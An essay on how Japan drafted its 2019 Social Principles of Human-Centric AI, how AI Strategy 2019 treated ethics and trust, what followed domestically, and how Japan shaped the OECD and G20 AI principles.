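# Ethics, trust and international cooperation in Japan's AI Strategy 2019

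## How the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI were written and what they say

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI are ethical principles for artificial intelligence that the government of Japan adopted on 29 March 2019. In June of that year the government made them the ethical basis of AI Strategy 2019, its national plan for AI. Over the same months Japanese experts brought the draft to talks at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies that was preparing its own AI principles. The Japanese text is about a dozen pages long and, by design, imposes no legal duties or penalties.

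The principles take much of their vocabulary from Society 5.0, the government's name for the society it wants Japan to become after the information society (Society 4.0). In the Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について* (2019), a set of slides from April of that year, officials described a "human-centred society" that merges cyberspace with physical space to grow the economy while also addressing social problems. In their examples, robots and self-driving cars let older and disabled people do more, and AI sifts through information when there is too much for people to handle. The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, the official English version, opens with the social problems, which Japan faces earlier than most countries: a falling birth rate, an ageing population, labour shortages, rural depopulation and rising public spending.

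An AI-Ready Society has changed enough to benefit from AI, or could start benefiting as soon as it needed to. Everyone knows enough about AI to use it at work and at home, companies assume in their plans that they will use it, and information is in a digital form that AI can analyse. The phrase came from the government's secretariat rather than the experts. The Cabinet Office's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the minutes of the drafting council's meeting of 13 December, records that Noriko Kondo, who ran a study group on technology for older people, complained that the phrase was very hard to understand. An official conceded that he did not know whether anyone abroad used it, and the final text explains it in a long footnote.

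### The council and its move

The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a committee of ministers chaired by the Chief Cabinet Secretary, decides AI policy. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates between ministries, does the staff work. In 2018 the experts drafting the principles worked under a different body, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council. At the end of the December meeting their chair, Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, proposed moving the group under the ministers' committee, and nobody objected. That committee was already working on an AI strategy, which was to include the principles. Sudoh also mentioned that the prime minister had just told the G20 summit in Argentina that Japan would lead the world in this field.

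The formal change came on 15 February 2019, when the council's name also changed slightly. At the next meeting, on 28 February, an official explained the change by saying that the government wanted to turn the principles into its unified position (Cabinet Office minutes, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録*, 2019). A ministry can ignore a paper by outside experts more easily than a decision by a committee of ministers, even if that decision has no legal force.

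The drafting council had 25 members. Eleven came from companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and Yahoo Japan. The vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony Computer Science Laboratories and also led the AI task force of Keidanren, the main business federation. Most of the others were professors or senior people from public research institutes, but they also included a lawyer, a doctor from the Japan Medical Association, and Kondo. No trade union had a seat. Members wrote the sections themselves, so the drafters were often people who worried about how much companies could bear. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, the lawyer, told his colleagues that he had worded the principle on fair competition carefully to avoid attracting much criticism.

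### Values, social change, principles

The council arranged the text in layers, with three values at the top. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool, do not rely on it too heavily, and are not subject to anyone using it to control their behaviour. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers social disparities and climate change, and the council wrote that Japan, as a science and technology country, has an obligation to help address them. In *ＡＩ戦略（有識者提案）及び人間中心のＡＩ社会原則（案）について*, the science minister, Takuya Hirai (2019), placed the same three values at the head of the experts' proposal for the AI strategy.

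Haruo Takeda of Hitachi, a member of the council, was uneasy with the term "human-centric". He told a UNESCO forum in Marrakesh in December 2018 that, on one view, the environment had suffered so much because humans had been put at the centre. He proposed "human-oriented" instead and said the idea was warmly received, but the council kept its title.

After the values, the document lists five areas in which society has to change: people, social systems, industrial structures, innovation systems and governance. People, for instance, should be able to recognise bias in data, and the council distinguished bias that comes from statistics, from social conditions and from the malice of users. The December draft also said that people would gain freedom from simple and heavy labour. Kitano disliked this because some people are good at such work and make their living from it, and their jobs may disappear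 whether they like it or not. The council cut the phrase from that passage, but a reference to liberation from simple labour remains a page later, under social systems.

The seven principles follow. The council addressed them to society as a whole, and above all to legislators and government bodies.

1. Human-centric: nobody may use AI in a way that infringes fundamental human rights. People decide for themselves how to use it, and those who develop, supply and use it share responsibility for the results according to the nature of the problem.
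2. Education and literacy: policymakers and managers must understand AI accurately, and developers should learn some social science and ethics. Everyone, from small children to the elderly, should have access to the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
3. Privacy protection: all who handle personal data, the government included, must protect it according to its sensitivity. AI that uses such data should give people a real part in managing their own privacy.
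4. Security: society must study and manage the risks, because AI cannot always cope with rare events or deliberate attacks. It must also avoid dependence on a single AI or a handful of them.
5. Fair competition: a country or company in which AI resources are concentrated must not exploit its dominance to collect data unfairly. The same goes for countries that would infringe another's sovereignty and companies that would compete unfairly.
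6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI must not lead to unjustified discrimination. People should get an explanation, suited to the case, of when AI is in use, how its operators obtained and used the data, and what they have done to make sure the results are appropriate.
7. Innovation: universities, research institutes and companies should work together across borders, and data from all fields should be usable across borders too, with privacy and security assured. The government must reform regulations that get in the way.

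The last item is odd in a list of ethical principles because it gives the state a duty to remove rules.

Under the Social Principles, developers and businesses should write their own principles for developing and using AI, in line with the values and the seven principles, and comply with them. The separate layer for developers and businesses contains little else. The December draft gave about six examples. Kitano remarked that the social principles already contained almost all of those ideas, and the published text has no examples.

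### What counts as AI

The council applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general" rather than defining AI in the usual sense. Read literally, that phrase covers much software that most people would not call intelligent.

Kitano gave the reasons in December. He said that AI has no clear definition, that things tend to count as AI once everybody calls them that, and that companies rarely use AI alone but build it into larger systems. If the principles covered only AI, a system's owner could avoid them by arguing that the system was something else, and he expected such arguments to be unproductive. Hiroshi Maruyama of the start-up Preferred Networks had the more technical concern that people tend to use "AI" to mean machine learning from data. He pointed to AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go without outside data, and expected methods of that kind to matter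 as much as machine learning.

The breadth of the definition of AI drew more criticism than anything else in the introduction when the government asked for public comments. The Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する対応（案）* (2019), the secretariat's table of replies, records that the Japanese Bankers Association, the electronics industry association JEITA, Fujitsu, a research institute on information law and one private individual found the definition too broad and vague. Inside the council, Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN conceded that they had a point. Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan suggested borrowing the definition of the European Union's expert group, under which AI is a system that shows intelligent behaviour. Kitano replied that the boundary of "intelligent behaviour" was also vague, and that nearly all advanced systems would soon include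 AI, so the two descriptions would be equivalent.

The council kept its wording and moved the defence of it from a footnote into the main text. The wording does not make clear who should follow the principles. This would be a serious fault in a law, but it matters much less here because the principles are not binding.

### The clause on human rights

The principle on human-centric AI begins by prohibiting any use of AI that infringes fundamental human rights. In December the council argued over where those rights come from.

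The secretariat had first listed a few values, such as freedom and equality. Koichi Hori, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, replaced the list with "the constitution" because readers could infer that any value not listed was open to infringement. Sudoh then added "of Japan" to specify which constitution. Kitano thought this wording was too narrow. He said that the idea of human rights may widen, but the Japanese constitution is almost impossible to amend, so a principle tied to it would become outdated.

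Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, saw two options for the council. It could write "the constitution and international norms", which a Japanese reader would take to mean Japan's constitution and a Canadian reader Canada's, with the international human rights covenants applying to both. The covenants also protect privacy, which the Japanese constitution does not list, and they would cover Britain, which Ohya gave as an example of a country without a constitution. Or the council could write only "fundamental human rights", on the theory that such rights exist by nature and no state gets to define them. Ohya expected the shorter wording to cause fewer disputes, but every reader could interpret it as they pleased, and some government might claim the preservation of national unity as a human right. He called the longer wording the attacking choice and the shorter one the defensive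 choice.

Hori and Kitano wanted the longer wording, but Fukuoka preferred the short one. He argued that a state can write a bad constitution, for example one without freedom of religion, and that a principle based on "the constitution" would allow it. If the council had to cite a document, he preferred the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the covenants.

Sudoh put off the decision. The review council's draft for public comment, *人間中心の AI 社会原則（案）*, had "the constitution and international norms", and the final Japanese text, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *人間中心の AI 社会原則* (2019), kept that wording. Fukuoka's objection holds only if the constitution limits what international norms can add. The more natural reading seems to be that international norms supply whatever a poor constitution leaves out, though the wording does not settle it. The English version, "the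 Constitution and international standards", is easier to misread, because a Canadian may well take the capitalized "Constitution" to mean Japan's.

### A text without legal force

Sudoh had opened the December meeting by correcting a press report. On 27 November the *Nikkei*, a leading business newspaper, had run a front-page story that described corporate accountability as the main pillar of the principles and also mentioned legislation. The story prompted worried inquiries. Sudoh told the members that neither the government nor he and Kitano had any such intention. He said that, as at the OECD, the aim was to develop best practice and the text was non-binding. He thought a *Mainichi* headline that put using AI ahead of regulating it was closer to the council's position.

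The doctor from the Japan Medical Association later asked whether the text was meant to resemble a constitution, a law or a guideline, and whether anyone could punish a breach. Sudoh replied that it was a non-binding statement of ideals, and that he hoped others would write guidelines to reflect it. The secretariat agreed. The final document uses the words "non-regulatory, non-binding" only in the passage on developers' principles, but the seven principles are also non-binding, because nothing else in the text creates an enforceable duty.

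The *Nikkei* story also affected the wording. Fukuoka took it as a warning that the public would read ideals as obligations, so he looked for sentences that sounded like obligations. One required any AI system that used personal data to ensure the data's accuracy and to let the person concerned be substantially involved. Thinking of targeted advertising, he pointed out that even the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, went little further than a right to object to automated decisions. Ohya, one of the drafters, answered that they had intended something far weaker than the GDPR and had said so in the footnotes. Kitano thought nobody reads footnotes. The published draft changed "must" to "should" and limited the requirement to the parts of the data that bear on privacy.

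The fairness clause also changed during drafting. The December draft called for data that was as complete and fair as possible. Urakawa said that ordinary companies would then hardly be able to build AI, because sensor data always has gaps and some people never put the sensor on. Yutaka Kidawara, from the national communications research institute, asked whether a speech recognition system that handled one dialect would have to handle them all, and suggested fairness within the system's design concept. This explains an otherwise unclear phrase in the English text, "Under AI's design concept, all people are treated fairly". On accountability, the draft called for an explanation of how an AI system operates. Ohya and Nakagawa had that changed to an explanation of what ensures appropriate results, since Nakagawa doubted that anyone could explain the inner workings in a way people would understand.

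Each of these changes has a decent reason behind it, but they all weakened the text. It never had penalties, and the changes left very little in it that anyone could accuse a company of breaching.

### The public consultation and the European draft

The council's draft became public on 27 December 2018, according to the communications ministry's *AIガイドライン比較表*, a table comparing AI guidelines. The Cabinet Office received 115 comments between 15 January and 14 February 2019, 23 from eight individuals and 92 from ten organisations. The organisations were mostly technology companies and their associations, including Intel, IBM Japan, Salesforce and the software lobby BSA, and many supported the principles in general terms.

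Most of the amendments were small. JEITA had suggested reordering the introduction to help win over developing countries, and the secretariat moved Japan's problems up to directly after the world's, so that Japan's would read as part of the world's. The council added that not all AI raises the risks of using personal data. At BSA's prompting, it also added that there should be mechanisms to deal with cases where AI does threaten to harm individuals. It said that explanations should suit the use of the AI as well as the situation, and it extended the call for trustworthy data to include algorithms.

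Members turned down several other requests. One commenter wanted protection for trade secrets, which the council had not debated. Another wanted the government to open up its own data, but the council feared that promising this would go beyond government policy. The final text includes neither. A commenter also objected that it was too absolute to say that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events and attacks. Tomoyuki Higuchi, who headed the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, said that softening the statement would lose a warning against blind faith in AI, and the original wording was restored.

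The sharpest disagreement was over human intervention. JEITA had suggested leaving room for people to step in, as a check on excessive automation. The secretariat drafted a sentence to that effect and pointed out that the EU's draft ethics guidelines, published nine days before Japan's, had similar ideas, such as a stop button for a malfunctioning AI. The members who spoke opposed the idea. Nakagawa said Europeans still regarded AI as a tool that humans could fully control, whereas the Japanese would rather have people and AI work together towards a good result. Hori cited research on aircraft collision avoidance, where AI does better than humans in many cases. Kitano went furthest, arguing that once a system has proved its quality, requiring a human in the loop means accepting lower quality and, in the end, deaths.

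That is a good argument about systems that work, but the stop button was for systems that have gone wrong, and the members said little about those. Kitano suggested a milder line about designs that allow intervention in some circumstances, but it went no further. The final text still says that people decide how to use AI, but it doesn't say that they should be able to interrupt it.

For the same meeting, the secretariat had compared the Japanese and European documents principle by principle and judged their content broadly similar. The European draft was less specific on education but stronger on building ethical and legal rules into a system from the design stage. It also had a checklist for putting the guidelines into practice, which the Japanese text lacks. Only the Japanese text included fair competition and innovation, which the secretariat thought Japan could present abroad as its own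 contribution. They appear there partly because the Japanese principles were written for legislators and ministries, which routinely deal with market power and regulatory reform.

"Broadly common" also deserves some caution, because scholars dispute whether the world's non-binding AI principles really agree or only appear to. Hatakeyama and Oiso describe this dispute in *AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質*. Their own study, which mainly concerns a different set of Japanese principles from the communications ministry, found that principles under headings that looked identical differed in content. Similarly, on human intervention, the EU and Japan both put humans first but disagreed over whether a person must be able to stop the machine.

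The final Japanese text has a footnote, added late, that repeats the EU experts' list of serious concerns on which they could not agree: identifying people without their consent, concealing that a system is AI, scoring citizens without their consent, lethal autonomous weapons, and possible longer-term dangers. The footnote describes these as matters for Japan, too, to examine in future as necessary. The English version omits the footnote.

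## What AI Strategy 2019 promised on ethics and trust, and what followed

Ten weeks after adopting the Social Principles, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a committee of ministers, adopted *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), a national plan that gave the principles a place in policy. The plan is mostly about the economy. In it, the ministers admitted that Japan was not competitive enough in AI and had fallen behind the leading American and Chinese companies. Most of the plan deals with schools, research and fields such as health care, farming and transport, and a one-page chapter covers ethics.

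Near the start, the ministers wrote that the strategy respects the three values. A few lines later they condensed the three into a single aim, a "sustainable society that incorporates diversity", which leaves out dignity. The omission may be only loose drafting, but dignity was the value that covered the warning against using AI to control people's behaviour, and none of the plan's four objectives addresses it. Those objectives concern skilled workers, industrial competitiveness, technology for a diverse and sustainable society, and international leadership.

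According to the English translation of AI Strategy 2019, companies need "to comply with the Social Principles of AI", but the plan sets no penalty for ignoring the principles and doesn't require companies to report on them. In the same sentence, the ministers asked companies to offer talented people internationally competitive pay, which suggests that neither request was binding.

The opening chapter presents ethics mainly as a way to gain public acceptance of AI. The ministers listed what acceptance would require: technology that keeps systems safe and sound, such as cyber security and AI ethics; better public knowledge of AI; good communication between its operators and users; and benefits that people can feel. Counting ethics as a technology is odd, but it explains much of the plan, which turns ethical problems such as bias into research projects. If acceptance is the test, a system passes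 even when people accept it without knowing what it does, although the call for better public knowledge partly guards against this.

### The ethics chapter

In chapter IV, the ministers argued that pursuing convenience too far could increase AI's harmful effects, and that a high ethical outlook rooted in culture was needed to limit them. This was their reason for the social principles. The rest of the chapter surveys work elsewhere, including that of the EU, the OECD, Canada, Singapore, UNESCO and an international conference of data protection commissioners. The chapter does not name any specific harm from AI.

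It has one objective, to spread the Social Principles and set up a system of international collaboration, with two initiatives under it:

- By fiscal 2020, which ended in March 2021, make the seven principles take root in Japan. This fell to the Cabinet Office's science and innovation staff and the ministries of communications, education, health and economy.
- By fiscal 2021, build a multilateral framework on the principles, and consider in the process how to prevent "ethics dumping". The foreign ministry and the Personal Information Protection Commission joined the others for this.

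The justice ministry has no part in either initiative, which fits a plan that did not set out to make law.

The official translation uses "establishment" for the first initiative, although the ministers had already adopted the seven principles in March 2019. The Cabinet Office's Japanese text uses *teichakuka* (定着化), which means getting something to take root, and specifies "within Japan", which the translation omits. So the initiative aimed to get people in Japan to act on existing principles. The multilateral framework, by contrast, was something new that the ministers meant to "build".

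AI Strategy 2019 did not define what taking root would look like, so officials could declare almost any amount of activity a success. Elsewhere the plan set a measurable target for 20 per cent of the bodies that manage infrastructure to adopt new inspection technology by 2020, and all of them by 2030. It could have set a similar target for ethics, such as the share of large companies with their own AI principles, or the number of ministries that check AI systems against the principles before buying them.

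Ethics dumping means doing unethical research in countries or regions with looser ethical rules. For example, a laboratory that could not test face recognition on unwitting people at home might run the trial abroad. The problem suits a multilateral framework because a country can't stop the practice just by tightening its own rules, and doing so may even push more research overseas. But a framework would only help if it included the countries with loose rules and if its members did more than agree on wording. The ministers gave the term a one-line footnote and did not explain how prevention would work.

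### Trust as an engineering problem

In AI Strategy 2019, "trust" more often concerns whether a computer can verify that data is genuine than whether people are confident that an AI system will treat them properly, which is the word's usual meaning in AI.

The Trust & Security section is in the chapter on industry and society, under data infrastructure. Its first aim is a data-sharing system that allows mutual authentication with the United States and Europe, meaning that each side accepts the other's proof that a document, sender or set of data is genuine. The economy ministry was to propose an international standard for the AI life cycle and for AI quality, including data quality, by fiscal 2021. Protection against impersonation and tampering was due the same year. An infrastructure for distributing trusted data, with access control and user ratings, was due by fiscal 2023. The section's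 other aim is to use AI against cyber-attacks.

An annex on research comes closer to the concerns of the Social Principles. Under the heading "Trusted Quality AI" it has four items, all due by fiscal 2025:

- privacy technology that protects personal data and so encourages its circulation;
- theories and techniques for removing a broad range of biases from data, algorithms and the way people operate AI;
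- a theoretical account of how deep learning works, so that people can understand the grounds for its results, along with tools that make an AI's judgements easier to follow;
- methods for testing the quality of an AI system within a clearly stated purpose, with high-risk uses in mind.

The third item is the most ambitious. It gave two ministries until March 2026 to explain how AI works internally, although the drafting council had settled for less. The deadline was optimistic, but the ministers at least treated the lack of an explanation as something to work on.

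This kind of engineering can support trust in the ordinary sense. A hospital has more reason to rely on a diagnostic system if someone has tested it for its intended use. But authentication can show that a bank's data is genuine, not whether the bank should use it to refuse someone a loan.

### What the government delivered

In a June 2020 follow-up to the strategy, Japan's Cabinet Office reported progress on eight of the nine items under "ethics and other" and said that all four items due in fiscal 2019 were on schedule.

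However, all four came from the strategy's closing chapter, not from the ethics chapter, whose two initiatives had later deadlines. The four were a review system for the strategy, a study of intellectual property, a contribution to a conference on African development, and a G20 agreement on AI ethics. G20 ministers had reached that agreement two days before the date on the strategy.

The follow-up marks both ethics initiatives as continuing. As evidence that the principles were spreading, the Cabinet Office cited ministry guidelines consistent with them, a model university curriculum in data science and AI, and coverage in two government white papers, and called this a big step. These examples are good evidence that officials had circulated the principles, but they don't show that any company had changed what it did. The Cabinet Office seems to have seen the problem, because it also described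 working out how to build mechanisms to uphold the Social Principles and the G20 AI Principles as an important task. It added a study of AI governance, covering regulation, standards, guidelines and audits.

After the fiscal 2020 deadline passed, the ministers adopted AI Strategy 2021 on 11 June 2021. The new strategy still included the initiative to make the seven principles take root, according to *報告書2021（概要）* (2021), a summary report by the Conference toward AI Network Society, the communications ministry's expert group. The Cabinet Office had also reconvened the council that drafted the principles. A later agenda for the council lists discussions of UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics and the use of AI by public bodies abroad, neither of which was a check on what Japanese companies were doing.

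The follow-up lists GPAI, which Japan helped to found in June 2020, as a new, separate initiative and leaves the target of a multilateral framework open. Officials evidently did not think that joining GPAI had met the target, although it was the most obvious candidate for the framework. The follow-up's ethics chapter repeats the phrase about ethics dumping but reports no work on it.

Progress was easier to identify in engineering. In an item-by-item table, Japan's Cabinet Office recorded that Japan had hosted a joint committee of the two main international standards bodies in October 2019. There, Japan did preparatory work for a standard on the AI life cycle and secured an agreement to cooperate on AI quality. Domestically, ten providers of electronic certificates and timestamps had agreed on common data formats and protocols, and officials had set priorities for timestamps, remote signatures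 and e-seals. Research centres had written roadmaps for Trusted Quality AI, and the government had added research that would combine ethics and other humanities with mathematics and computer science.

Even so, the Cabinet Office wanted faster work on mutual authentication and the quality standard. Trouble with applications for relief payments during the pandemic had also exposed a more basic weakness, that public data systems were poorly connected.

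Japan's Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022) repeats the three values and the call on companies to comply almost word for word. The government added a goal of "Responsible AI", paired with cyber security as part of the country's resilience. It also conceded that its measures had not yet had their full effect on skills, competitiveness, research or the building of a diverse and sustainable society. The English version, which officials drafted with a machine translator, misnames the 2019 principles that the government had set out to spread, calling them the "Human-centered AI Social Principles".

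### From principles to guidelines and a law

The communications ministry published its AI Utilization Guidelines in August 2019. It had issued a draft in July 2018, before the council drafting the Social Principles finished its work, so the guidelines are not simply a product of those principles. James Wright traces this history in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), an article in *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*. He sees the Social Principles as essentially a combination of the ministry's two earlier sets of guidelines, one for developing AI and one for using it. That slightly overstates the overlap, since the Social Principles also include fair competition and innovation, which the ministry's lists of principles omit.

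The Utilization Guidelines have ten principles, with voluntary measures for each. Their basic ideas include dignity, diversity and sustainability, and the ten principles include privacy, security, fairness, transparency and accountability. The guidelines go further than the Social Principles on human intervention, which the ministry included, where appropriate, under the principle of proper use. But Wright notes that the guidelines, unlike the Social Principles, do not specifically mention human rights.

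Other ministries produced more specialised texts. A list from Japan's Cabinet Office has fourteen entries, some of them unfinished. It includes a guideline on the quality of machine learning (June 2020), a handbook for consumers (July 2020) and a guideline on judging the reliability of AI used for safety in industrial plants (November 2020). These are more practical than the Social Principles, whose general call for security would give an engineer at a chemical plant little help in judging whether an AI inspection system is reliable.

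In March 2020, the agriculture ministry published model contract rules for AI and data. It planned to select projects for subsidies so that their contracts would follow those rules. The arrangement was meant only to encourage data sharing while protecting farmers' know-how, but it shows that a government can press people to follow voluntary rules without passing a law. The strategy's ethics chapter contains no similar arrangement.

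Some companies acted on their own. In a collection of company policies from the industry association JEITA, the electronics firm OKI reports that it adopted AI principles in September 2019, three months after the strategy, and that it trains all its staff in AI and holds workshops on the risks. The government had hoped for this kind of response. But this is OKI's own account in an industry publication, so it is weak evidence about companies in general.

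Generative AI then created problems that the existing principles could not fully handle, according to slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. These included leaks of confidential information, disinformation, copyright infringement and job losses. In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries merged their main guidelines into the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which they revised in March 2025. The new guidelines are based on the three values of 2019 and keep all seven principles in some form. Safety is now a separate principle, and fairness, transparency and accountability each have their own heading. Education, fair competition and innovation come last, as matters on which companies should work with the rest of society.

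Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act created an AI headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms and a basic plan, which the cabinet first approved in December 2025. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy. The government can look into cases where the misuse of AI has harmed people's rights and can give guidance, but the act contains no fines. It doesn't turn the seven principles into legal duties, though it has a general provision on transparency, which it links to risks such as crime and leaks of personal information. The law therefore keeps the 2019 strategy's division of labour, in which the state promotes and guides AI and expects companies to behave responsibly.

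### The charge of ethics-washing

Wright argues that Japan engaged in ethics-washing on a national scale, using ethical language to look responsible while putting off regulation. He analysed official documents and interviewed three experts who had helped to write the principles. He argues that the government treated ethics as something to add after the technology, mainly to reassure the public. It also used its principles to gain standing abroad, and perhaps even more to impress an audience at home. He says Society 5.0 places both the risks of AI and the promised equality in the future. He sees a deeply conservative approach behind the progressive language, one that reproduces existing inequality and discrimination.

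The strategy supports Wright on the first of these points. It treats ethics as a condition of public acceptance, and a year later the Cabinet Office was still asking how to achieve what the principles set out. One of Wright's interviewees also described a proposal to rule out military AI, in keeping with the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war. Council members hesitated because the subject was so political, and they dropped the proposal to make international agreement easier. This fits Wright's claim that acceptability abroad shaped the text.

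Wright has less evidence for the claim about inequality. He cites the researcher Arisa Ema's finding that women made up only 13.8 per cent of the members who created the Social Principles, and adds that all nine managers of Moonshot, a flagship government research programme, were Japanese men. These figures are embarrassing for a government that promised a society without barriers of gender, but they only describe who held the posts. Showing that the policy reproduces discrimination would call for cases in which AI systems treated people unfairly and the government's approach let it happen, and the article gives none. The idea that officials pushed all risks into the future also fits badly with the guidelines on machine learning and industrial plants, which deal with systems already in use or close to it.

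Defenders of non-binding rules had their own reasons. In minutes from autumn 2018 published by Japan's Cabinet Office, Sudoh, who chaired the drafting council, said it had to avoid hindering research and the use of AI while making sure that society could govern it properly. One of Wright's interviewees recalled that computer scientists expected humans to lose control of AI, while legal scholars insisted that humans must keep it. They could all accept an abstract text: "We refrained from writing principles in a manner like legal code". In 2019 the economy ministry argued that, instead of using fixed rules, the state should set goals and combine them with incentives and stronger accountability.

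The argument that voluntary guidelines can be updated faster than laws has held up fairly well. When generative AI arrived, the ministries could rewrite their guidelines without waiting for parliament. But a government that relies on voluntary rules needs a way to check whether companies follow them, and the economy ministry calls for more accountability in return for fewer fixed rules in its version of the argument. The 2019 strategy's ethics chapter gave companies the flexibility but included no means of holding them to account.

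## From the OECD Recommendation to the G20 AI Principles

International leadership was one of the four objectives of AI Strategy 2019, and Japan had been working towards it since 2016. On 29 April that year, the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, met her G7 counterparts in Takamatsu. According to The Japan Times (2016), she proposed basic international rules for developing AI and introduced eight principles, including human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy. She said her colleagues generally supported further discussion.

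Tagui Ichikawa, a researcher at Hitotsubashi University who had sat in for an absent member of the drafting council, writes in *AI原則の体系化と今後のガバナンスの方向* (2020) that the Japanese delegation handed out its eight principles, but that the ministers' joint declaration did not explicitly mention AI principles.

In January 2015 the research institute of Japan's communications ministry announced a study group on the future of intelligent technology, citing the idea that computers would surpass human abilities in 2045. As far as Ichikawa knows, no government had started such work earlier. The group's report that June recommended drawing up principles and used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as one reference. By 2016 the ministry had a more practical model, the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines. These had no legal force, but many countries later built them into their data protection laws. Ichikawa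 thinks the ministry expected AI principles to become law eventually in much the same way.

Japanese companies objected strongly to the next version, which the communications ministry published in July 2017 as the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions. The ministry called the draft non-regulatory and non-binding, and left out any mention of stricter rules later. It had also added a ninth principle, on making AI systems work together, to the existing eight: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. In the ministry's comparison table, controllability covers testing a system in advance and having humans, or other trustworthy AI systems, supervise it. Transparency means being able to check inputs and outputs and explain results, but developers would not have to disclose algorithms, source code or training data.

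The ministry took this work to the OECD. It described its plans at the organisation's first AI event in November 2016. In October 2017 it supported a conference in Paris, where it presented all nine principles. The conference summary covers several of the same problems, such as discrimination by algorithms, privacy and security, but not the Japanese list.

### The OECD's expert group

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to create AIGO, a group of more than 50 experts, to prepare a recommendation on AI. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Japan's experts were Osamu Sudoh, who chaired the Japanese council drafting the Social Principles, and Susumu Hirano, one of its members. They presented the principles to AIGO while the council was still writing them.

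Sudoh reported back in December, after two meetings. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he said that the United States had not been keen on the recommendation at the first meeting but had cooperated actively from the second, though he gave no reason for the change. He also said that the OECD's staff and other countries thought highly of Japan, and that a member from MIT had called the council's work excellent. Sudoh was reporting on his own success to his own council, so the praise is weak evidence of influence, but he had less reason to embellish the American position.

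At its second meeting, in Paris on 12 November, the OECD group spent eight or nine hours on the draft and settled on two parts, one with general principles and one for policymakers. It was already discussing human-centred values, well-being, transparency, fairness and accountability. The Japanese council did not publish its draft until 27 December, which also complicates any claim that the OECD followed Japan. The OECD's work also influenced Japan's. Sudoh told the council that its own text needed more on governance and more encouragement for industry because the OECD was actively writing about both.

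Sudoh thought the OECD would struggle to define AI, because its staff had shown the experts a long list of definitions and nobody could agree on one. The OECD Recommendation eventually defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This is much narrower than the Japanese council's definition, "highly complex information systems in general".

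After meetings at MIT in January and in Dubai in February, the digital policy committee approved the final draft in March, and the OECD adopted it on 22 May 2019. The 36 member countries and six others signed up to it, according to The Japan Times (2019).

### What the G20 agreed

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019 and chaired a meeting of trade and digital economy ministers in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. AI had never been on a G20 agenda before. The main uncertainty was whether the ministers could agree on the OECD's principles, since China and Russia belonged to the G20 but had not signed them.

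They could, within limits. In the *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), the ministers committed themselves to a "human-centered approach to AI", guided by the G20 AI Principles in an annex. They described the principles as non-binding and as "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI". Section 1 of the annex has five principles for AI actors, meaning the people and organisations that play an active part in designing, deploying or running AI systems:

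1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by extending human abilities, reducing inequality and protecting nature.
2. Human-centered values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and have safeguards such as the "capacity for human determination".
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to understand its results. Anyone it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
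4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should be able to trace the data and decisions behind a result, and should manage risks throughout a system's life.
5. Accountability: AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for following the other four principles, according to their role.

Section 2 has five recommendations to governments. They concern investment in research, the data and infrastructure that AI needs, regulation that encourages innovation, skills and the labour market, and international cooperation.

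The G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1, which set out what others should do, but only "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, which are addressed to governments themselves. In diplomatic language, taking note of something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The ministers gave no reason for the difference. One recommendation asks governments to work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", which may have been awkward for members outside the OECD, but this explanation is a guess.

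Supporting Section 1 also required little of governments. China and Russia agreed that AI actors should respect democratic values, but the statement was non-binding and addressed to AI actors, so it did not oblige either government to change anything. On 17 June, eight days after the meeting, China published eight AI principles. None of the headings, as Ichikawa lists them, mentions human rights or democracy. Still, agreement on one text gave countries with very different political systems a common reference, which the OECD could not have achieved among its own members.

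AI Strategy 2019 followed on 11 June and still listed a G20 agreement on AI ethics among its targets. On 29 June, the heads of government confirmed the result in the *G20 Osaka Leaders' Declaration* (2019), committing to a human-centered approach and welcoming "the non-binding G20 AI Principles" without repeating the distinction between the two sections.

### Data Free Flow with Trust

Japan brought a second idea about trust to Tsukuba, called Data Free Flow with Trust. It is the view that countries should let data cross borders freely, and that they can do so only if people and companies trust that the data will be safe abroad. The ministers said that cross-border data flows increase productivity and innovation, but acknowledged that these flows also raise problems of privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security. They argued that dealing with these problems would strengthen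 trust and let more data flow. They also agreed that countries should respect domestic and international legal frameworks, and promised to help different frameworks work together.

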